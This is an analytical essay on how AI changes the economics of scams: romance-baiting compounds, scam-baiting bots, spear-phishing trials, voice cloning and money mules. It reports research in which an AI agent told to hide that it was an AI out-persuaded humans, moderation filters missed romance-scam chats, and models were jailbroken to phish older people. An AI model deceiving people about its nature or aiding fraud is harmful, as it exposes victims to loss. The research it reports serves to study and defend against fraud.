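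A second operation in the same document targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers, offered to recover the losses, and demanded a 15% "service fee" before handing over the supposed proceeds. Herley had suggested that past victims might be especially likely to fall for a recovery scam, which would give this group an unusually high density of likely victims. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate their messages.

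None of these groups had got rid of its staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were mostly fitting AI into their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which demanded activation fees and used ChatGPT to write and translate conversations. It also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that included flights, meals and housing. An operation that still flies in people to chat has not cut the cost of a conversation to cents. However, OpenAI sees only its own users, and a group running a downloadable model on its own computers could have automated much more. The technology is probably good enough to do so. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that chatbots matched or beat human "scammers" at building trust in week-long conversations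 with 22 people.

### Bots that waste the scammer's time

Volunteers known as scam-baiters answer scam emails and feign interest so that the scammer spends time on them instead of on real victims. In Herley's model, they also lower the density of victims among the people who reply. In the invented example, 150 fake replies at $20 each would wipe out the $3,000 profit from the implausible letter.

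Volunteers have limited time as well, so researchers have automated the work. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (Bajaj and Edwards, 2023) describes a four-week experiment, begun in April 2023, that divided 819 scammers' addresses at random between two versions of ChatGPT and a set of prewritten templates. The more successful version, which the researchers had told to act dull and gullible, received an average of 5.4 replies per conversation, with 2.8 days between a scammer's first and last emails. The templates received 3.8 replies over 1.3 days. In either case, the scammer's actual work was a handful of messages.

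*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a larger system that ran for five months, with a person checking the AI's messages before they were sent. The system wrote to 2,638 scammers' addresses, got replies from 1,285 of them, and received 9,320 messages in total. If each of those took five minutes to write, they took scammers about 780 hours, roughly what one full-time scammer would work in the same period.

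That cost largely disappears if a chatbot writes the scammer's side. At 20 cents per reply, defenders would have to send 95,000 fake replies to cancel the profit from the plausible letter, and they would also have to pay for their own bots. Scammers can also test for bots. One scammer asked Bajaj and Edwards's software to resend its first email, which the software could not do because it had no memory of the conversation. Defenders have since made their decoys more convincing, and in 2026 SC Media described a platform that gives each decoy a set of social media profiles.

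Baiting can still hurt a scammer who automates the conversations, because it can expose the mule accounts used to collect payment. In 466 of the conversations that Siadati and colleagues studied, the scammer named a mule account, typically within about three days, and the organisation running the system passed such information to banks. A chatbot can keep up any number of conversations, but it must eventually tell a willing victim where to send the money, and the scammer must replace each account that a bank closes.

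## Romance-baiting: the cost of weeks of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many people call this pig butchering, but some researchers avoid the name because it demeans the victims. An absurd scam letter puts off most of the people who would never pay, but a romance has to be believable, so the scammer may talk to someone for weeks before finding out that they won't pay.

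Scammers accept weeks of conversation because each victim can bring in a lot of money. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes Simon, an American widower who lost $800,000 within months of meeting "Emily" online. Reporters traced Emily and Simon's money to a scam compound in Myanmar. Compounds are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal gangs house the people who write the messages. Traffickers brought many of these workers there under false pretences. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) describes one such worker, a 26-year-old Kenyan who flew to Bangkok for a customer service job and spent four months in a compound on the Thai border.

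### Three stages, two kinds of staff

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how scam compounds work. They interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The scam has three stages. In the first, contact, a worker sends "wrong number" texts or writes from a fake dating profile. Within a few conversations, the worker has to learn the target's age, job, city and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts.

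The second stage, trust-building, takes weeks or months of daily messages from an invented person. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the gang chose because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. Even a conversation that leads nowhere can take days. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a chatbot that poses as a victim to study scammers. In its example, the scammer chatted for five days before suggesting another app.

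In the third stage, extraction, senior staff take over. They show the victim a fake trading site, which one worker said a gang could buy for a little over $200. They let the victim withdraw small "profits", press for increasingly large deposits, and invent fees or account problems when the victim tries to take the money out.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using staffing data and floor plans that survivors drew. Contact and trust-building occupied 87% of the staff, and the remaining 13% handled extraction, management, laundering and the technical systems. Contact and trust-building consist mostly of scripted text, so they look like ideal work for a chatbot.

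But the 261 workers who make up 87% of the staff probably account for a smaller share of the cost. The 39 or so senior people presumably earn far more than these workers, many of whom are captives. The gang also has to pay for buildings, protection from local officials, stolen or purchased identities, and laundering. We don't have a compound's accounts, but we can apply the cost-share rule to two sets of assumptions.

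| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a senior employee relative to a chat worker | 10 times | 3 times |
| Chat workers' share of payroll | 40% | 69% |
| Payroll's share of all costs | 50% | 80% |
| Chat workers' share of all costs (s) | 20% | 55% |
| Total saving if chat becomes ten times cheaper | 18% | 50% |
| Total saving if chat becomes free | 20% | 55% |

Either saving would be worth having. Neither comes close to the 87% that the staffing figure seems to promise.

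### AI as a tool for the workers

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they asked said that staff used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to make rough drafts sound more fluent or upper-class, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and suggest replies to victims' messages. Face-swapping software was also routine on brief video calls. Managers feared government surveillance, so they told staff to avoid Chinese models.

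Automation had made less progress. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described practices such as generating many variations of an opening message, or having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. No interviewee described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage, let alone the entire scam.

This is good evidence about the compounds the interviewees came from, but weaker evidence about the whole industry, because Gressel and colleagues found many of them through charities and networks of trafficking survivors. A gang that ran its conversations entirely by software would have few captives, and so few survivors to interview.

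OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. The gang often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. The Cambodian dating-agency scam from the previous section had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Its staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final extraction. The scammers wrote that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

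By 2026, some workers had software made for scamming. C4ADS (2026), a security nonprofit in Washington, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One manages conversations across 15 messaging platforms, generates automatic replies and passes victims from one scammer to another. The other translates more than 100 languages and includes a role-playing chatbot that users can load with knowledge of a particular industry. The chatbot would help a worker with little education pose as an engineer, for example.

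ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, shows what such tools can do for a single worker. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in a month. That is nearly 1,700 people a day, or about two a minute over a 14-hour shift, so most can have received only a message or two. The software probably helped him most with making contact and early screening. His supervisors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love, much less than the weeks others describe.

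The same set of tools also monitors the staff. C4ADS found that one program combines more than 20 AI models to analyse workers' behaviour and track the emotions in targets' replies, probably to check whether workers are meeting their quotas. Older methods are still in use too, and Koorimannil said that his supervisors patrolled the desks with electric batons.

### Is captive labour really cheaper than a model?

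Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use a model through an API, which connects it to a company's software. This is surprising because text from a model is generally thought to be almost free.

As a rough estimate, suppose an automated scammer sends each target 20 messages a day. Before each reply, a convincing agent has to reread its invented life story, notes on earlier days and the latest messages, and it may need a second step to make the reply look human. Assume two steps per message, each reading 3,000 tokens and writing 40. (A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) While the insiders were giving their interviews, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. GPT-4o mini, a smaller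 model, cost $0.15 and $0.60.

| Conversations at once | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, per month | GPT-4o mini, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $350 | $17 |
| 100 | $1,150 | $57 |

The cost of a captive worker is harder to establish, so we'll assume $300 to $1,500 a month for food, lodging, guards, any pay and a share of the recruiter's fee. On that assumption, the insiders could well have been right about the better model, particularly for a gang whose workers were already handling many conversations each, but they were wrong about the smaller one unless it was too unconvincing to use. Models at least as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet have since become much cheaper, so by late 2026 the price of generating text is unlikely to stop a gang from automating.

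The net cost of a captive may also be lower than our range, or even negative. Compounds work people for 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Fortune (2025), and recover part of what they spend on them. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that the compound had billed workers for "breathing seaside air". The network in Poipet, Cambodia, that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. Some captives also pay to get out. Chainalysis traced one ransom from the KK Park compound in Myanmar to a cryptocurrency wallet that also held scam proceeds, in a pool worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A gang that replaced its captives with software would lose this income and have to write off the recruiters' fees it had already paid.

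On the other hand, software doesn't need dormitories or guards to stop workers escaping, and it gives the police no building to raid, so Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on compounds to push gangs towards automation. So far the gangs seem to have responded mainly by moving. Satellite images in the Associated Press investigation show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025. Gangs probably wouldn't build so many compounds if they expected to need far fewer people soon, although compounds have other uses and could quickly become a bad investment.

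AI companies could make automation more expensive by blocking scammers, but they would struggle to identify them from individual messages. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three widely used moderation filters. The filters flagged some of the conversations, but only for harmless sentences. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of a comparable set of tax scams, which contain threats and demands. A romance-baiter's messages are kind and attentive until the gang asks for money, and by then a human has usually taken over. Investigating whole accounts works better. OpenAI found the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, which could see a different part of the operation.

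A gang that automates its conversations also needs profiles to send messages from. Gressel and colleagues report that the identities used to set up profiles often cost $70 to $100 each. Koorimannil worked across dozens of profiles. If each needed its own identity at that price, two dozen would cost about $1,700 to $2,400, which is more than the monthly cost of either our assumed labour or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gang's costs could therefore depend more on how often platforms shut down its profiles than on whether a person or a machine writes the messages.

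### How much a worker brings in

The effect of cheaper chat on profit depends on how much money the chat produces. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei traced money through the public transaction record, starting from cryptocurrency addresses in victims' reports. They estimate that scam networks moved $27.8 billion a year into suspicious accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges between 2021 and 2023. The estimate ranges from $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion, depending on how strict the tracing rules are.

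These figures measure money moving through exchanges, not money stolen. They may include the gangs' other business, and they miss any address that nobody identified. The blog post *More on pig butchering* (2024) points out that a magazine article reported $75.3 billion of such flows, from an earlier version of the study, as $75 billion stolen from victims, although the flows included some double-counting. Chainalysis counts only what it can link to scams. It puts cryptocurrency scams of every kind at more than $12 billion in each of the past five years and expects the 2025 total to exceed $17 billion.

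Griffin and Mei cite an estimate that compounds hold about 220,000 people. Dividing $12 billion and $27.8 billion by that number gives $55,000 to $126,000 per captive per year. This range is very rough because some of the money comes from scams outside the compounds and some victims pay by bank transfer. Still, we assume a worker costs $3,600 to $18,000 a year, which is 3% to 33% of what the worker brings in.

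A gang that paid nothing for its chat labour would gain something, but it could gain about as much, $5,500 to $12,600 per worker, by persuading a tenth more of its targets to pay. A model that was worse than a person at winning trust could easily lose the gang more in takings than it saved in labour. A model that was better than a person would be worth using even at a higher price.

### The week-long experiment

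In the experiment behind the Wired report mentioned earlier, Gressel and colleagues tested how well a model wins trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers didn't know this. Of the 32 who began the main study, 22 finished.

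Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks but left out the romance. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to converse and GPT-4o to summarise previous days. Other software split up its messages, added typos and delayed its replies. The researchers told the agent to conceal that it was an AI.

At the end, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000 if the partners were equally trusted). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. On two of the individual scales, including reliability, the difference could have been due to chance. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Some briefly suspected it, but most accepted its excuses,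 even after it forgot a volunteer's name.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's.

With 22 people, those percentages correspond to ten volunteers and four. Each volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a standard test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may also have wanted one app more than the other.

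The experiment's human partners were university staff, and Gressel and colleagues argue that real scammers, with months of practice and desperate motives, would probably have done better. More importantly, a real compound's alternative to full automation is a worker who already uses ChatGPT. A captive worker with a good model might be as attentive as the model alone. The experiment didn't test that pairing, so it doesn't measure how much a gang would gain by removing the worker.

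The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, whereas most real targets drop out after a message or two. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over retirement savings. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that only a human can build trust. The software was at least competitive with people over a week in 2025, using a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Do gangs that buy AI earn more?

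If AI made scams much more persuasive, scams that use it might take in more money. The best-known attempt to look for this effect is Chainalysis's comparison, which found that scams with visible payments to AI vendors took in 4.5 times as much as others. Burns Koven reports from the same comparison that the scams linked to AI vendors had median revenue of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for the rest, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89.

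Burns Koven takes the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and the larger revenue as a sign that it makes them more persuasive. The second inference doesn't follow, because revenue and transfers are both about nine times higher. The average transfer is therefore nearly the same size in each group, roughly $138 and $133, though these figures are only a guide because they mix a median with an average. The first group seems to be taking in more payments of a similar size, whatever the reason.

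The size of the gangs could explain both this and the overall gap. A better study would follow the same gangs before and after they bought the tools, and compare them with gangs of similar size that did not buy them.

Another problem with the comparison group is that Chainalysis can see cryptocurrency payments to Chinese-language AI vendors, many of them on Telegram, but not a ChatGPT subscription paid for by card. All 34 of Gressel and colleagues' recent interviewees reported using ChatGPT, so many of the scams in the "no AI" group probably involved it too, and that group can't serve as a baseline. The Associated Press reports that buyers of the two sets of tools C4ADS examined took in tens of millions of dollars, but that figure has no baseline either.

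After comparing the scam operations it has disrupted, OpenAI concluded that how a scam reached its targets played a significant role in its success, regardless of how much the scammers used AI. This suggests that AI may not be the main difference between successful scams and the rest. The fake dating agency reached its targets by paying for advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining.

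Chainalysis has also found that, since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, even after adjusting for trends and seasons. This dip could help show whether software is replacing human scammers, because software would keep working through the holiday. If software ran most of these scams from start to finish, the dip should shrink, although it might persist if the launderers still took the week off.

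### Extraction and laundering

Even the gangs that automate most will probably keep people for the last stage, extracting the money. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that compounds give this stage only to their most skilled staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. These staff have to notice when a victim is getting nervous, answer objections on the spot, and make the fake trading site match what they are saying. It makes little sense to save a few dollars on an hour of conversation that may decide whether a victim sends $100,000.

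Senior staff's capacity could become the next bottleneck. Suppose a division's senior staff can handle 120 victims a month, and its chat workers currently bring them 100. If AI doubles the number of people who reach the final stage, 80 of them will have to wait each month, and some will lose interest or talk to a sceptical relative. The gang could train more senior staff or let a model do some of their work. The fake dating agency has begun using a model this way on a small scale, though people there still decided how much to demand and when to stop.

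Scam networks also have to move the money they take. Griffin and Mei estimate that they paid about 0.33% of the amount they moved in transaction fees, while older estimates of launderers' commissions range from 4% to 20%. Low transfer fees partly explain how the business grew so large before it had much help from AI. But the 0.33% covers only transfers on the blockchain, not the cost of turning the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. For that, a gang needs accounts at an exchange, or a laundering network that has them, and people willing to put their names to those accounts.

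## Spear phishing and impersonation: the cost of tailoring each message

In phishing, a criminal pretends to be someone else to get a person to click a link, give up a password or make a payment. Most phishing is bulk mail, such as a fake password warning sent to everyone at a university. In spear phishing, the criminal first learns about a particular person and then writes a message for them, perhaps mentioning a colleague or a current project. Unlike a romance-baiter, who does most of the work after the target has replied, a spear phisher does it before sending anything, for people who may never open the email. The spear phisher accepts a higher m, the cost per message in the profit equation, in the hope of raising r, the share of people who respond.

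### What a targeted victim has to be worth

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares two criminals with the same budget. Carl sends everyone the same message, so doubling his audience costs him very little. Klara works on each target separately, so doubling her audience doubles her costs. Let N be the number of people a criminal reaches, Y the share who fall for the attack, and V the average amount taken from each victim. Klara earns at least as much as Carl if

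N(Klara) × Y(Klara) × V(Klara) ≥ N(Carl) × Y(Carl) × V(Carl)

or, after rearranging,

[Y(Klara) / Y(Carl)] × [V(Klara) / V(Carl)] ≥ N(Carl) / N(Klara)

Herley takes the figures for Carl, the mass attacker, from the Storm pharmacy campaign, which sent 350 million emails for about $2,800 in sales. If Carl only broke even, he also spent $2,800. At the US minimum wage, the same money would pay for 386 targeted attacks by Klara, each taking an hour. Carl therefore reaches about 900,000 times as many people, and Klara has to make up that factor through the share of targets who fall for the attack (Y) and the average value extracted from each victim (V).

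Klara, who tailors each attack, can make up most of her extra cost per target by getting a larger share of targets to pay than Carl, who sends mass spam. Only one Storm spam email in 12.5 million led to an attempted purchase. If one in 100 of Klara's targets paid, her success rate would be 125,000 times Carl's, and she would need about $725 from each victim to do as well as Carl did with $100. If one in 1,000 paid, she would need $7,250. Klara should therefore pick people who visibly have a lot to steal and ignore everyone else, which Herley thinks is one reason so many people with poor security come to no harm. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) still classed well-researched spear phishing as an attack that can't scale.

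Carl could also tailor his bulk mail slightly. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a targeted one, which is 4.5 times as many. The same improvement would have raised Storm's revenue from about $8 per million emails to $35, so tailoring would have been worth less than 0.003 cents per email. In recent experiments, AI tailored emails for three or four cents each. That is at least a thousand times what tailoring would have earned Storm from selling pills, so AI tailoring makes sense only where victims are worth far more.

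### Four kinds of email

Early language models were worse at phishing than people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using an expert method.

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested a tool that searches the web for a person, writes a profile of them and composes an email. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups.

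| Email | Tailoring | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated | Individual | 54% |
| Automated, then checked by a person | Individual | 56% |

The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. Checking and editing the AI's work took less than three minutes, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per email.

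Each group had only about 25 people. The 54% click rate for automated emails comes from 14 clicks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts wrote a single email, about research jobs for students of any subject, so the experiment didn't compare AI tailoring with human tailoring. The result suggests that one good message for a narrow audience can do as well as messages tailored to each person in it.

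The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), adds that a formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, so only five of the other 13 recipients (38%) clicked. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it makes the equal scores for humans and AI look even less reliable.

### A trial with 7,741 employees

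The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run during staff phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers' software searched the web for each employee's email address. Small models running on their own hardware then summarised the results and wrote a suitable email, such as a conference invitation. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote emails to 100 employees using the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each.

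| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

For generic emails, AI writing made no visible difference. For tailored emails, the person got 14 more clicks per 100 than the AI but cost far more. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. At hourly wages of $5.47 to $34.55, the Russian and American averages that Heiding and colleagues use, the person's emails cost between $2.60 and $17 per click. Each extra click cost between $4 and $28, so tailoring by hand is still worthwhile for a criminal who expects to make more than that from a click.

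The near-tripling of the click rate that Czybik and colleagues report overstates the effect of AI tailoring. They could tailor emails only for employees with information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. About 600 employees with information online also received generic emails, and their click rates averaged 5.9% across the subgroups. The rate for tailored emails was about 1.7 times that. For the third of employees with the most information online, tailoring made almost no difference (6.3%, against 5.3% and 5.6% for the two generic emails). The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the details.

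Other features of the trial probably held the click rates down. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that phishing tests were coming, and a criminal could now use much better models than the trial did. Delivery was artificially easy because the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, although the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on the attacks.

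Personal details can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using four increasing levels of information about their jobs. Each increase raised the odds of someone saying they would click by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and reported only what they would do.

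Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has reported better results for AI. According to SecurityWeek, the company's AI-written emails were 31% less effective than its experts' emails in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Better models and more careful engineering might explain why Hoxhunt's AI outperformed people and the AI in Braunschweig did not.

Older people are a particular concern because they often have savings. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. The paper describes these 12 as "compromised", but none of them gave up a password or any money. The rate per email was 4.5%, about the same as for generic emails in Braunschweig. The study had no emails written by people, so it can't be used to measure what AI added.

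### From clicks to money

A click on a phishing link doesn't always lead to a loss. The person may close the page without typing anything, or type a password and change it an hour later, or the bank may block the transfer. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) estimated losses in the United States at $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of what a well-known survey had suggested. They calculated that 0.37% of American web users typed a password into a phishing site each year, guessed that criminals got into half of those accounts, and assumed a loss of $200 per compromised account. They warned that their figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

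None of the email experiments measured what people did after clicking, so Heiding and colleagues had to estimate that part of their profit model from other sources. They multiply the click rate by q, the share of clicks that produce money, and by $136, an industry estimate of the payoff. For q they use conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. At the median, assuming Russian wages, automated phishing earns $95 an hour, while the expert-written emails lose $2 an hour. This is the basis for the paper's claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

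However, the model counts 30 minutes of work for each person who receives the expert email, even though the experts wrote one email for the whole group. If we divide the 30 minutes among 24 recipients, the expert email earns $1.61 per person, slightly more than the $1.58 from the automated one. The AI has an advantage only when the audience is too varied for one email. The model also counts 15 minutes per person for generic spam, which costs almost nothing to copy.

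Without that charge, Carl does surprisingly well. In the model, sending an email costs one cent, and tailoring it with AI adds four cents. A budget of $100 buys 10,000 generic emails, which bring in about $3,700 at the median q, or 2,000 tailored ones, which bring in about $3,400. Each tailored email gets nearly five times as many clicks as a generic one but costs five times as much. Tailoring is the better choice when addresses are scarce, for example when the criminal wants to get into one particular company.

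We can use the Braunschweig results to see how much a higher click rate is worth. Tailoring 1,000 emails costs about $30, and the table gives the extra income they bring in at the same $136 payoff.

| Gain from tailoring | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 extra clicks (generic rate of 3.9%) | $50 | $195 | $655 |
| 41 extra clicks (generic rate of 5.9%) | $33 | $131 | $440 |

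The more careful comparison leaves a profit of about $3 at the lowest q. If launderers took half of the $136, tailoring would lose money. q could well be lower for tailored emails, because someone who clicks on a conference invitation has no obvious reason to type in a bank password.

A criminal who wants to break into an organisation may need only one person to make a mistake, which Czybik and colleagues see as a reason to worry about AI-tailored messages. But a generic email sent to 3,000 staff already gets about 120 clicks at a 4% click rate. Tailoring matters much more if only ten people have the access the criminal wants. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 34% at a click rate of 4%, 65% at 10%, and 94% at 24%.

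### Cloned voices and faces

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. They were all fakes. Police said the criminals had made them in advance from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

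AI seems to have been important here, because the written message alone hadn't been convincing. But criminals had faked video calls without AI before. From 2015, a French gang posed as the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people to help pay ransoms for hostages. One member wore a silicone mask on video calls, and the gang took more than €50 million.

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier in writing and ask an employee to send money to a new account. Most criminals who impersonate executives don't need AI to do it. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. In 2022, before most criminals had a good chatbot, it received 21,832 complaints, with losses of $2.74 billion. Many victims never report such losses, but these figures show no sign of a large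 increase from AI by 2024.

Klara's inequality suggests that making labour free adds little to spear phishing, because labour was already a small expense compared with the prize. A criminal who spends an hour on each attempt, values that hour at $34.55 and keeps half of $129,000 would break even with one success in about 1,900 attempts. AI can add more by raising the success rate, q, as it did at Arup, where it persuaded someone who had doubted the message.

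Cloning a voice costs almost nothing. In January 2024, automated calls to New Hampshire voters played a fake recording of President Biden. The man who made it told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Listeners often mistake a clone for the real speaker, judging the two to be the same person about 80% of the time in Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025). Faking a live conversation is harder because the criminal has to answer questions. In July 2024, someone imitating Ferrari's chief executive on the phone hung up when a manager asked which book the chief executive had just recommended.

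It is often unclear whether criminals who imitate relatives used AI at all. In July 2025, a Florida woman lost $15,000 after a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying after a car accident. She believed the voice was a clone, and it may have been. But callers have long deceived people with a script and convincing crying. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that had taken more than $21 million from older people in over 40 states. The scheme relied on call centres around Montreal and people who collected the cash from victims' homes.

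A scammer who clones a grandchild's voice has to find a recording and identify the grandparents, while one who uses a general script can skip that work. AI research tools could reduce it. Heiding and Lermen cite official data showing that older Americans' reports of high-loss impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. We can't attribute that growth to cloning, though, because it began before good clones were widely available, and a criminal posing as a bank or a government agency doesn't need to imitate a specific person's voice.

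### Phishing as a tragedy of the commons

If AI makes phishing easier, more people will presumably try it. Herley and Florêncio argue that having more phishers can reduce the total amount stolen. They compare phishing to fishing in open waters, where anyone can fish. Fishermen have a reason to continue as long as they make a profit, so together they catch too many fish and leave too few to breed. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. In phishing, the equivalent of the fish is the money available to steal, which shrinks as victims lose money and become more careful with what they have left.

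In the model, people keep taking up phishing until an hour of it earns only what it costs, including what they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose phishers work E hours a year in total and each hour brings in 20 − E/50,000 dollars. These numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on the starting level of costs.

| Cost of an hour of phishing | Total hours | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
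| $15 | 250,000 | $3.75 million |
| $8 | 600,000 | $4.8 million |
| $2 | 900,000 | $1.8 million |

If the cost falls from $15 to $8, phishers steal more. If it falls further, to $2, they work 50% more but steal less than half as much. Herley and Florêncio thought mass phishing was already past the point where the total stolen peaks, since a survey found that 66% of people had received phishing emails. They accepted that the argument fails when something keeps newcomers out, or when costs are so high that phishers stop before that point.

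Before AI, tailored phishing took skill and about half an hour per target, so few criminals could profitably use it on ordinary people. Making it faster and easier would probably raise the total stolen, at least at first. It could also enlarge the pool of potential victims by making it worthwhile to target people whom criminals used to ignore. Criminals who study one company's suppliers and payment habits aren't competing with everyone else for the same victim, although a company that starts confirming payments by phone after one fraud becomes harder for any criminal to defraud.

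Criminals may have begun to adopt AI on a large scale only recently. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that AI-generated emails made up less than 5% of the phishing attacks Hoxhunt saw for most of 2025, then increased 14-fold late in the year. This increase doesn't show whether criminals are making more money. Herley and Florêncio warn that a rise in phishing can be a sign of falling returns, just as fishing boats stay at sea longer when fish are scarce. They also suggest that stories of easy money keep attracting beginners, and that experienced phishers may do better by selling them services.

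Even if more tailored phishing would at first raise phishers' total returns, they may still have to compete for money mules. Herley pointed out in 2010 that when criminals need mules to empty bank accounts and mules are scarce, stealing more passwords only lowers the value of each one. AI could help phishers steal many more passwords, but they would still be competing for the same mules.

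## Stolen bank accounts: the difficulty of getting the money out

A phisher who has someone's bank password can log in and order a transfer, but keeping the money is much harder. In the United States, a federal rule, Regulation E, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer, usually to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and many banks promise to refund everything. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) work out what those refunds imply about the transfers.

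Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse almost any transfer that takes only a password, because banks refund customers for theft. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, a dishonest customer could send her own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect the refund. No bank could afford refunds if every customer could do this. Taking money out for good requires more than a password, such as a card and PIN at a cash machine with a camera, or identification and a signature at a Western Union counter.

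### Why the thief needs a mule

A money mule turns the reversible transfer into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from a stolen account to a mule who believes they have a real job, perhaps as an "account manager" for a foreign firm. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires the rest abroad. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

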